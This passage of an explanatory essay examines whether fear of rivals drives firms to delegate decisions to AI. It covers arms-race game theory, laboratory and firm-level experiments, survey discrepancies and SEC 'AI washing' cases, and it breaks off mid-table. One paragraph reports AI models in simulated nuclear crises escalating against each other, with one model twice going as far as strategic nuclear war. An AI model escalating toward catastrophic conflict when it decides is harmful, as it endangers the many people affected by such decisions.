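Some real firms would lose almost nothing by delegating early, some would be ruined, and many fall somewhere between. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that these in-between cases can make a tiny doubt far more dangerous.

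In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. For the insurers, let *c* be a firm's cost of delegating early, including the errors it risks and the lessons it gives up. Let *m* be the gain from being the only one to delegate, and *d* the loss from being the only one that hasn't. (Baliga and Sjöström write μ for *m*.) If both firms review, each gets 0.

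Suppose Alder thinks Birch will delegate with probability *p*. Delegating is then worth (1 − *p*)*m* − *c* to Alder, and reviewing is worth −*pd*. Alder delegates if

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*.

Now suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 10. A firm with a cost below 0.5 delegates whatever its rival does, and 5% of firms are like this. Every firm can therefore work out that its rival will delegate with a probability of at least 5%. Putting 0.05 into the formula gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975, so firms with costs up to 0.975, or 9.75% of all firms, will delegate. Every firm can work that out too, and a probability of 9.75% leads firms with costs up to about 1.43 to delegate. The table shows the share of firms that delegate after each round of this reasoning, for three values of *d*.

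| | *d* = 8 | *d* = 9.5 | *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Round 2** | 8.8% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| **Round 3** | 11.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| **Round 10** | 18.9% | 32.6% | 40.1% |
| **Final share** | 20% | 50% | 100% |

The rounds take place in the managers' heads. Nobody sees anyone delegate between one round and the next, and nobody receives any new information.

When *d* is 10, the reasoning eventually applies to every firm. An insurer with a cost of 9 delegates and ends up with −9, but it would have had 0 if both firms had kept their reviewers. Its rival almost certainly also wanted both firms to keep them. The chance that both firms are the kind that would delegate regardless is one in 400.

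The results are also very sensitive to *d*. Raising it from 9.5 to 10, or about 5%, doubles the share of firms that delegate. Nobody could measure so precisely what an insurer loses by falling behind, so the model is useful for explaining how a spiral might happen but not for predicting one.

The final shares for *d* = 8 and *d* = 9.5 come from a formula that Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, derived for evenly spread costs. In both cases some firms have costs above *d*, so they keep their reviewers even if they are certain that the rival has delegated, and they act as a barrier. The 2004 paper assumes that there are no such firms. It then gives a general test for whether the spiral reaches everyone, called the multiplier condition:

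*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*,

where *F*(*c*) is the share of firms with costs of *c* or less. In words, a firm of any cost would rather delegate than be caught out, if it expected every firm with a lower cost to delegate. When this condition holds and *m* is above zero, the only equilibrium is for everyone to delegate. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the condition holds once *d* reaches 10.

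The initial doubt can be almost arbitrarily small. If *m* is 0.01 and *d* is 10, only one firm in a thousand would delegate regardless, yet every firm ends up delegating. But the share passes one half only after 693 rounds of reasoning, and a board of directors would probably not get that far.

### What stops the reasoning from spreading

In the two-type game, a 5% chance of facing a bad rival is far too small to rule out restraint. The spiral needs firms that are only slightly less eager to delegate than those already doing so, so that each group can frighten the next. Suppose 5% of insurers would delegate regardless, and all the others have costs between 5 and 7. Even with *d* at 10, the second round reaches only firms with costs up to 0.975. None of the other insurers have costs that low, so the share that delegates stays at 5%.

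The spiral is therefore possible partly because insurers are very unsure how much early delegation would harm a competitor. This suggests that the danger is greatest when a technology is new and insurers know little about that harm. Published error rates might reduce the danger if they showed that almost every firm had a lot to lose by delegating early.

The spiral also needs uncertainty about both firms. If everybody knows that Birch's cost is 6, Birch will delegate only if it thinks Alder is at least 58% likely to. Since only 5% of firms in Alder's position would delegate regardless, Birch can safely hold back. Alder knows this and can hold back too, unless it is one of the 5%. Baliga and Sjöström also show that even costless messages can stop the spiral if firms that would delegate regardless are rare enough.

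Baliga and Sjöström assume that one side's cost reveals nothing about the other's. This fits two governments with different politics better than two insurers that buy their claims system from the same vendor, because an unreliable system would make early delegation expensive for both insurers. They contrast their model with one by Carlsson and van Damme, in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of their shared payoffs. Each then makes the choice that would be best against a rival equally likely to choose either option. With *m* at 0.5 and *d* at 10, an insurer in this second model delegates if its cost seems to be below 5.25. Two insurers are better off if neither delegates, whether their costs are both 5 or both 6, but they would both delegate at 5 and both hold back at 6.

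### Spirals in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested whether people reason this way by running the 2004 model as an experiment with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once for money against an anonymous opponent and chose between options labelled X and Y. X stood for building weapons, though the instructions didn't say so.

Khan used three costs instead of a continuous range. One player in ten had a cost of 3, four in ten had a cost of 5.1, and the rest had a high cost. The gain from building alone was 5 and the loss from being the only one not to build was 11. Players with a cost of 3 should build whatever the other player does. A 10% chance of facing a builder raises the threshold for building to 5.6, which gives the middle group enough reason to build too. With half the players building, the threshold rises to 8.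 In one version of the experiment the high cost was 9, so the reasoning could stop there, but in the other it was 8, and the same reasoning could lead everyone to build.

In the first version, 22 of 40 players chose to build, close to the 20 that the theory allows if the high-cost players hold back. Under the theory, all 40 should have built in the second version, but only 26 did. The difference between 22 and 26 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.36). Khan suggests that players may have been unable to follow so many steps of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

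The payoffs may also explain the unclear result. A player who expects the other two groups to build earns about the same on average from either choice when the cost is 8, and roughly 50 pence less from building when it is 9. That difference was a weak incentive to choose differently, and a stronger one might have produced a clearer result. More than half of the players took the aggressive option in both versions, but the experiment doesn't show that the multiplier condition was the reason.

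Players who expected their opponent to build were significantly more likely to build themselves, as the theory requires. However, Khan asked about their expectations after they had chosen, so some may have answered to justify their choice. When pairs could exchange messages before choosing, only 3 of 40 players built in either version.

Khan also tested whether an outsider could start a spiral. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a provocateur can make two sides more afraid of each other just by talking. A software vendor might do this by hinting to each of two insurers that the other was about to automate. In Khan's experiments, a third party recommended a choice to the players. In some versions, more players then chose the aggressive option, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

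Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a longer contest in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize, but the more often it had chosen Unsafe, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

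Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. The findings about rivalry come from analyses they carried out afterwards, on 338 participants.

In those analyses, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For someone whose own last choice was Safe, the odds were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

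The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis also controlled for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were estimated to play Unsafe more.

Participants in this experiment saw their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race. The results therefore concern how people respond to a rival they *know* has cut corners, rather than one they merely suspect. Only the first-round choices came before anyone had seen the rival move, and those are hard to interpret because Unsafe paid 1.4 more than Safe in each round whatever the rival did. Even a player with no fear of the other side had a good reason to choose it.

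The same payoffs can also produce different results with different players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises in which AI models made the decisions. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly against each other, GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated more slowly, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never spiralled. Yet GPT-5.2 twice went as far as strategic nuclear war when it had a deadline. A theory based only on payoffs would not account for GPT-5.2's restraint or for the effect of the deadline.

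### When being last hurts more than being first helps

A firm's response to suspicion depends on how *c*, its cost of delegating early, compares with *m*, the gain from being the only firm to delegate, and *d*, the loss from being the only one that hasn't. Alder should delegate if *c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*, and this rule covers four cases.

| Alder's cost of delegating early | Alder's best choice | Effect of suspecting Birch |
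|---|---|---|
| **Below both *m* and *d*** | Delegate whatever Birch does | None |
| **Above *m* but below *d*** | Do the same as Birch | Can make Alder delegate |
| **Above *d* but below *m*** | Do the opposite of Birch | Can hold Alder back |
| **Above both *m* and *d*** | Review whatever Birch does | None |

So suspicion can cause delegation only if being last hurts more than being first helps. This is less common than it may sound. If two insurers compete for a fixed number of customers and every customer is worth the same to both, whatever one gains the other loses. Then *m* and *d* are about equal, a firm's cost is unlikely to fall between them, and what Alder believes about Birch makes almost no difference.

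Several things could make *d* much larger than *m*. An insurer that is already short of money might fail if it lost a tenth of its customers, but would only be somewhat richer if it gained a tenth. Managers might expect a small bonus for automating first and dismissal for automating last, in which case their own payoffs, rather than the firm's, would form the stag hunt. The best example is Jervis's state that only wants to keep what it has. It has little use for a lead, but could lose its independence if it fell far behind.

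The first row is the prisoner's dilemma. It includes markets where the winner takes nearly everything and, as Baliga and Sjöström note, conflicts where striking first brings a large advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a game of this kind. Its model multiplies the opponent's AI capability by the intensity of the rivalry, then subtracts the result from a country's own capability to get that country's security. An extra unit of capability therefore adds the same amount to a country's security whether or not the opponent is racing, so the country's beliefs about its opponent don't affect what it should do.

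That result depends on leaving the danger of a misaligned system out of the measure of security. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a more distant one. If governments thought the two risks were comparable, the race could become a coordination game, as in the result Tan reports, and each government's choice would again depend on its beliefs about the rival.

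Repetition can have a similar effect. Jervis pointed out that if players expect to meet indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble a stag hunt, because each would give up the chance to cheat if the other did too. This may partly explain why participants in the AI race experiment reacted to their rivals even though Unsafe paid more in every single round. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies for their game. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

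In the third row, suspicion has the opposite effect. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because each side finds the choice less attractive when the other makes it. Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty can promote peace in these games because it restrains greed. Suppose *m* is 6 and *d* is 2, with costs again spread evenly from 0 to 10. If firms were certain that their rivals would keep reviewing claims, 60% would delegate. Once they allow for the chance that rivals will delegate too, the share drops to 43%.

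Insurers whose customers will pay for a human decision could be in this position. Two armed forces could be too, if their automated systems might trigger each other by accident and each force would rather be a little slower than have both sides delegate. But a force that convinces its rival that it has already handed over control gives the rival a reason not to do the same, so both have an incentive to delegate early and make sure the other side knows it.

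## Do firms adopt more AI when they learn that competitors use it?

Firms that expect their competitors to use AI tend to plan on using it too, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. A manager who finds AI promising will expect both her competitors and her own firm to want it. Economists have therefore told randomly chosen firms how common AI is among their competitors, and compared them with firms that received no figures.

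Three large experiments have tested whether firms adopt more AI when they learn that competitors use it. Cullen, Faia and colleagues worked with the Bank of Italy (*The Innovation Race*, 2025), and Baumann and colleagues worked with the European Central Bank (ECB). Menkhoff followed German firms for a year (*Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, 2025).

### What firms believe about their competitors

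Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 annual survey of Italian firms, and about 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees answered them. Each firm first reported whether it used robots, generative AI or predictive AI. It then estimated what share of firms of similar size in its sector, "potentially your competitors", used robots or AI. After that, half of the firms, chosen at random, read the share that the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey. This was 58% for food companies with at least 50 employees, for example, and 17% for trading firms with fewer than 50. Every firm then forecast its competitors' use in 2027 and reported its own plans.

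The firms underestimated their competitors' AI use by an average of 24.6 percentage points. About 93% underestimated it by at least 2.5 points, and only 5% overestimated it by that much.

Baumann and colleagues found a smaller error in the same direction. Their sample was 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, surveyed mostly by telephone in November and December 2025. A senior executive at each firm estimated what percentage of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in the firm's own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. The average estimate was 14 percentage points too low for the home country and 7 points too low for the three large economies. Executives also seemed to know little about the level of AI investment in their own country. The average home-country estimate was between about 12% and 22% in every country and had almost no relation to the actual rate.

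These errors are only as reliable as the "true" figures used to calculate them. Baumann and colleagues took theirs from an earlier round of the same survey, dividing firms by country, sector and size, and the smallest group had three respondents. About 28% of firms in the ECB survey had invested in AI, whereas EU statistics cited by Cullen and colleagues show that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025. The questions and samples differ, so both figures could be right. But an executive who had seen the EU figure and answered 16%, the average estimate for the home country, would have looked badly informed in the ECB study. The Italian error is harder to explain away, because firms there put the combined use of robots and AI at about 13%, when 23% of the surveyed firms used robots alone.

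If the errors are real, firms do not typically overestimate their competitors' AI use. Even executives who say they fear falling behind may underestimate how many competitors are ahead of them. If competitors' adoption makes a firm's own adoption more attractive, a firm that underestimates it will tend to adopt later than it would if it were accurately informed. Disclosing accurate figures would then speed up adoption, contrary to the hope that disclosure will calm a race.

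### What changes when firms see the figures

The Italian firms only partly adjusted their expectations to the new information. Firms that received no figure expected 19.3% of their competitors to use robots or AI in 2027, and firms that read one expected 27.4%. Yet 17 of the 22 figures the researchers gave out were above 27.4%, and they described use only up to the end of 2024. Cullen and colleagues estimate that firms gave the new figure about a quarter of the weight and their own first estimate three quarters.

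The share of firms planning to use robots by 2027 rose from 37.6% to 44.3%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.029). Plans for AI hardly changed. Among firms that read a figure, the share planning to use predictive AI was 2.1 points higher and the share planning to use generative AI was 0.2 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, the experiment was too imprecise to rule out increases of 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, which would be close to the 6.7-point effect on robots.

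Among the firms that received no figure, those that expected more competitors to adopt were more likely to plan on using all three technologies. This correlation alone would suggest that beliefs about competitors drive plans for both AI and robots, but the experiment did not support this for AI.

Cullen and colleagues also estimated how strongly a firm's adoption plans respond to the adoption it expects among competitors. In their example, two firms underestimate competitors' adoption by 10 percentage points, and only one reads the true figure. That firm raises its forecast by 8 points and becomes 6 points more likely to plan on adopting, a response of 0.75 points (6 ÷ 8) for each point of changed belief. The researchers combined such comparisons across firms with different initial errors and estimated a response of 0.704 for robots. Their estimates for predictive and generative AI were 0.020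 and 0.066, neither distinguishable from zero.

A response of 0.704 is large enough for a spiral to add substantially to adoption. If every firm reacted this strongly and correctly foresaw the others' reactions, a subsidy that directly raised adoption by one point would lead to a further 0.7 points, then another 0.5, and so on, until adoption was about 3.4 points higher. With a response of 1 or more, the increases would not die out by themselves, and the margin of error includes such values, since it runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.1. The calculation is only a rough guide, partly because the firms' beliefs were about robots and AI together, while the response is for robots alone. The Italian firms were also very poor at foreseeing what others would do.

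Cullen and colleagues report another weakness in the estimate. It depends on what each firm believed before reading the figure, but about 95% of firms filled in the questionnaire in a way that let them go back and change earlier answers. Some apparently did. In the group that read a figure, suspiciously many "first" estimates matched it exactly. Firms interviewed in person couldn't go back, and their answers showed no such pattern.

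To get round this, the researchers used the firms that had received no figure to work out how estimates varied with characteristics such as sector, size, exports and use of technology. They then replaced every firm's own answer with the predicted one. These predictions capture only about 28% of the variation in what firms believed, so they add a lot of noise. The figure of 0.704 relies on them, but the rise from 37.6% to 44.3% doesn't, and neither does the average error of 24.6 points, which comes only from firms that had no figure to copy.

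Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons why firms responded with robots and not with AI. About half of the firms were planning to use AI anyway, which left less room for an increase, and most firms using AI were still experimenting with it, so their example may have seemed less urgent to follow. The figure that firms read may also have mattered because it combined robots and AI. A metalworking company told that 59% of similar firms used one or the other could reasonably have taken this as news about robots.

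Baumann and colleagues gave firms accurate information about competitors' investment in AI specifically, and those firms planned to invest more in AI themselves. They expected to put 10.13% of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that received no information (*p* < 0.001). The informed firms learned about domestic and foreign competitors at the same time, so the researchers separated the two effects by comparing firms that had been more wrong about one group with firms that had been more wrong about the other. For each additional percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put another 0.570 percentage points of its own investment into AI. Beliefs about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect (−0.224, *p* = 0.157).

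The Italian and European results conflict less than they seem to. Cullen and colleagues measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues mainly measured how much it planned to spend. When Baumann and colleagues tested whether beliefs about domestic competitors affected the choice to invest in AI at all, they also found no significant effect. News about competitors may lead firms that already want AI to spend more on it, but not lead other firms to start using it.

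In the European experiment, a small minority of firms had overestimated AI use among their domestic competitors, and Baumann and colleagues report that learning the true figure led these firms to plan less AI investment. They estimate that a firm whose guess was 20 points too high would cut AI's share of its investment by about 2.8 points. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing that overestimating rivals' AI use raises spending on AI. The evidence is thin, though, because the statistical model assumes that overestimates and underestimates have equal and opposite effects, and most of the data come from firms that underestimated.

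### From plans to behaviour

Neither experiment shows that firms carried out their stated plans. Some respondents who had just learned that they were behind may have reported bigger plans only to avoid looking behind. Cullen and colleagues doubt this, because embarrassment should have raised AI plans as well as robot plans. That argument doesn't apply to the European experiment, which covered only AI.

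Follow-up data would settle whether firms act on their plans to adopt AI. *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), the registration of the Italian experiment, describes a second survey about twelve months after the first and a comparison with employment records. The version of the Italian study revised in February 2026 still reports only plans. *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025), the registration of the European experiment, says that a second survey might not be feasible, and the results published in June 2026 also cover only plans.

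Menkhoff's German experiment measures what firms did. Its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), describes three groups of about 2,000 firms each. One group would receive no information. Another would read about recent studies in which generative AI had made workers much more productive. The third would read how many firms in its industry used AI, according to a survey from the year before.

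The figures the third group learned were accurate but a year old, so they were probably well below competitors' current AI use. The share of German companies using AI rose from 13.3% to 27% in about a year, according to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Firms that received information became more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity, but no more certain. A year later, the information had made AI adoption more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is the only one of the three experiments to show that information changed actual adoption. But Menkhoff links the change to beliefs about productivity, which both kinds of information could raise, so the result isn't evidence that fear of competitors made firms adopt AI.

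There is also reason for caution about the other two experiments, because respondents may lack the authority to act on what they learn. If an accounts assistant at Alder fills in a questionnaire and learns that most insurers use AI, the board may never hear about it. The ECB's interviewers spoke to senior executives, but in Italy only 53% of firms said that a manager, or someone working closely with one, had helped with the answers.

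Firms that already used AI responded to news about their competitors in another way, by cutting their prices. So an insurer that fears a competitor has options besides handing more decisions to AI. Alder could respond to Birch's faster payments with cheaper policies and keep its reviewers, at least while it could afford to.

### Fear of falling behind, or learning that AI works?

All three experiments offer some evidence on whether firms were afraid of their competitors or learning from them.

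The European experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier for Alder, which was to see whether Alder responds to an insurer in a country where it sells nothing. Firms changed their beliefs about competitors at home and abroad, but only the beliefs about domestic competitors affected their plans. Fear of losing customers to domestic competitors would explain this, but firms may also learn more from those competitors than from foreign ones. A Portuguese insurer that wants to know whether AI can handle its claims would learn more from other Portuguese insurers, who work in the same language and under the same laws, than from German ones. Baumann and colleagues accept that their result fits both explanations.

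Another approach is to compare markets, since fear should matter more where many firms compete than where a few dominate. Both research teams grouped their firms by market concentration. The table shows the estimated response to a one-point increase in the share of domestic competitors expected to adopt or invest.

| | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy: plans to use robots** | 0.567 | 0.734 |
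| **Twelve countries: AI's share of investment** | 0.803 | 0.418 |

The European estimates point towards fear and the Italian ones, if anything, point away from it, but neither comparison is reliable. The difference between the Italian estimates could easily be due to chance. In the less concentrated European markets, the information didn't shift the two beliefs separately enough to give a trustworthy estimate. A standard measure of this was 2.57, and researchers usually want at least 10.

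Market concentration may also be a poor measure of how much firms fear their rivals. Cullen and colleagues infer from the strong response in concentrated Italian markets that learning must play some part. But a market shared by Alder and Birch alone would count as highly concentrated, and each would have good reason to watch the other. Only a monopolist has no rival, and the researchers compared markets above and below median concentration, not monopolies with other markets.

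Menkhoff's design better separates competitive pressure from learning about the technology, because one group of firms learned that AI works without learning anything about competitors. The responses of the group that read about its own industry are harder to interpret, since news that others use AI is also a reason to think it is useful. But firms in this group that already used AI knew from experience what it could do for them, so their price cuts look more like a response to competition than to news about the technology. Firms that didn't yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business after reading the figure, which one wouldn't expect if they had mainly been afraid of falling behind.

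An experiment that only reports what competitors do cannot completely separate the two motives, because a rival's decision to adopt AI is both a threat and evidence about how well AI works. An experiment could separate them better by telling some firms that their competitors had adopted AI only to collect a subsidy. Those firms would learn little about how well AI works, but their competitors would be just as far ahead.

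### Using AI, spending on it and letting it decide

All three experiments measured adoption or spending rather than delegation. An insurer could double its AI budget after learning that its competitors use AI and still have a person decide every claim. In the European survey, 70% of firms used AI to some extent, but only 9% described their use as significant. When firms that used AI chose their main reasons from a list, lower personnel costs made up just 12% of the answers. Most of the Italian firms with AI were experimenting with it or using it in a limited way.

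Firms that underestimate how many rivals use AI may still overestimate how many let it make decisions. Suppose Alder's managers think that 20% of insurers use AI for claims and that half of those let it decide. They would put the share of insurers that delegate at 10%. If 40% actually use AI but only one in ten of those lets it decide, the true share is 4%. The managers would have underestimated adoption by half, but their estimate of delegation would be two and a half times the true share. Firms can probably learn about adoption from advertisements and suppliers, but it is much harder to see from outside whether a person still makes the decisions.

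Managers also usually suspect a particular competitor, but the researchers asked what share of similar firms in a sector use AI. A manager can underestimate that share and still be wrongly convinced that her closest competitor has automated everything.

Learning about rivals' AI use may also affect delegation more or less strongly than it affects AI spending. Delegation is harder to reverse than an AI budget, so firms may want much better evidence about their rivals before they delegate. But where customers quickly leave the slower firm, the pressure to delegate could be stronger than the pressure to buy software.

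No published experiment appears to have varied what firms believe about how much their rivals delegate decisions to AI. Researchers could ask insurers to estimate what share of their competitors pay or refuse claims without a person's review, tell a random half the true share, and check a year later which insurers had dropped their own review. The true share would be hard to find, because insurers might not want to disclose their practices, and those that did could mean very different things by "review".

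## Where do executives' beliefs about rivals come from, and what has early automation cost?

Firms in the field experiments underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, yet many executives say they fear falling behind. Few can find out how many competitors let AI make decisions, so they rely on what other companies choose to announce, usually to impress customers or investors.

### What a competitor can see

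In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna described this as the work of 700 full-time staff. A manager at another lender couldn't check how many of those chats were simple, or how many customers gave up. A year later, Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*).

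Announcements of job cuts are even harder to interpret. Bussewitz lists Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2026. Such cuts include jobs that a company considers redundant and jobs it cuts to free up money for AI. In the second case, AI may not have taken over the work.

Companies also expect more cuts than they make. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14% reported such a decline. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the following year had risen to 39%.

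Reversals get less publicity. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that develops employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms don't always announce them, partly because shareholders may have liked the original cuts. Suppose ten insurers announce that they now use AI to settle claims, and four later bring back their reviewers, but only one of the four says so. Competitors would think nine insurers still delegate claims to AI, when only six do.

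### Do 20% of firms use AI, or 88%?

An executive who looks for statistics instead of anecdotes about companies' AI use will find figures that differ by a factor of more than four. Official surveys gathered by the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, put the figure for 2025 at 20.2%, while McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* puts it at 88%.

| | Who answered | What counted | Share using AI |
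|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD, official surveys** | Firms with at least ten employees, outside finance | Use of AI by the firm | 20.2% |
| **OECD, large firms only** | The large firms in those surveys | The same | 52.0% |
| **McKinsey, 2025** | 1,993 people in 105 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 88% |

Company size explains part of the gap. Only 17.4% of small firms used AI, and they dominate the official average because they greatly outnumber large ones. McKinsey's respondents more often work for large organisations. In the 2026 survey, 36% came from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which doesn't correct for company size.

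But company size can't explain the whole gap, because the official figure for large firms is still 36 points below McKinsey's. Industry alone can't explain it either, since the OECD figure for information and communication companies, the heaviest users, is 57.3%. Much of the rest probably comes from who chooses to answer a survey about AI and from what the question covers. Someone whose marketing colleagues use a chatbot every day could truthfully report regular use in one function, while a colleague filling in a government form for the whole company might not think of it.

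In an OECD survey that recruited firms online, 61% of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms used at least one AI-enabled application, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report*. Official figures for 2025 were much lower, at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The online sample leaned towards firms that were already comfortable with digital tools.

Changes in survey wording also make the trend harder to interpret. McKinsey's figure rose by ten points between 2024 and 2025, but Tinkoff and colleagues note that the survey question changed from whether an organisation had adopted AI to whether it used AI regularly.

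None of these figures measures delegation. Only 7% of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 thought their organisations had fully scaled AI. By 2026, 40% of respondents at large organisations and 22% at smaller ones reported scaling AI agents in at least one function. Agents can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, so using them is closer to delegation, but a person may still approve what they produce.

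Firms in the European Central Bank's experiment guessed, on average, that only 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. They either hadn't seen the 88% headline figure or didn't think it applied to firms like theirs, so that figure probably isn't what frightened executives.

### When people were doing the machine's work

Some companies have claimed that AI was doing work that people were really doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought several cases over such "AI washing".

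Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it filed five documents with the SEC claiming that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A later version still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

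Presto also reported that at least 95% of orders went through without intervention. The company counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that investors weren't being told that AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Presto did use AI to recognise speech, but its claim about how much work it delegated to the AI was false. Entrepreneur lists Del Taco, Carl's Jr. and Checkers among Presto's customers. A rival chain might have believed the claim, concluded that machines were taking orders alone at these restaurants, and hurried to buy a similar system.

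The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) makes the related allegation that Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised over $42 million while telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO charged in artificial intelligence investment fraud scheme* alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes this as the first AI-disclosure case to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

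The earliest cases were against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI used client data to predict successful companies, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) found both claims false, and the firms paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, again without admitting or denying the findings.

Claims like these can mislead competitors as well as investors, so the settled cases document false signals about rivals. The allegations about Nate have yet to go to trial. The cases don't show that any competitor automated its own work in response.

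A competitor could also respond by exaggerating its own use of AI. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, argues that competitive pressure pushes firms to appear technologically sophisticated. If Birch falsely advertises fully automated claims handling, Alder might find it easier to make the same boast than to drop its review. The two firms would then keep escalating their announcements without delegating any decisions, but a third insurer that believed them might delegate its own.

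### Who are chief executives afraid of?

The most quoted evidence that fear drives AI investment comes from IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics. It found that 64% said the risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. In India, the figure was 69%. The chief executives also reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the return they expected.

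This finding is weaker than it looks. A chief executive who bought one small trial and one who replaced a whole department could both honestly agree with the statement. "Falling behind" could mean behind a particular competitor or behind the times. Investing before the value is clear is also often the only way to find out what the value is.

IBM also stands to gain from the fear it measured. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who weren't using AI and their own data to move forward were making "a conscious business decision not to compete". Chief executives who read the study would learn that most of their peers were worried and that IBM thought the worry was justified.

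Press coverage then overstated the result. The headline *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) makes a claim about the share of spending, but IBM had measured the share of chief executives who admit to some early investment.

Even allowing for all this, it seems odd that executives fear falling behind when firms underestimate how many competitors use AI. The fear may come from a few visible leaders, since a manager can underestimate the average competitor's use of AI and still worry about her closest competitor. Mousicos suggests that heavy spending by technology companies such as Meta could also signal to other businesses that they should be investing.

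The samples may also differ, since IBM questioned chief executives across 33 countries, while many of the European and Italian firms in the experiments were small or medium-sized. A manager may also think that few rivals use AI today but fear that most will within two years. We could separate these explanations by asking the same executives how many competitors they think have automated, which ones they worry about and what they expect next. If the fear comes from a few leading rivals, publishing accurate averages won't do much to calm it.

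Some executives seem uneasy about their own haste. In IBM's survey, 64% reported investing early out of fear, but only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. So at least 27% gave the first answer without giving the second. These answers don't strictly conflict, because an early investment can be careful, but they fit a long-standing idea in economics that managers sometimes copy others against their own judgement.

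### Why managers copy against their own judgement

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein attributed such copying to managers' concern for their reputations. In their model, some managers are good judges of an investment and others are guessing, and nobody knows who is which. Good judges tend to reach the same conclusion because they recognize the same truth, while guessers agree only by chance. If two managers disagree, that suggests at least one of them is guessing.

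An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the chief executives of Alder and Birch are each equally likely to be a good judge or a guesser. Before any testing, the AI system is as likely to be reliable as not. Good judges are right 80% of the time and always agree with each other, while guessers are right half the time. Birch's chief executive has delegated decisions to the system. Alder's own assessment of the system is unfavourable, so its chief executive must choose between following that assessment and copying Birch.

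If the board assumes that both executives acted on their own assessments, it will later judge Alder's chief executive as follows.

| | System proves reliable | System proves unreliable |
|---|---|---|
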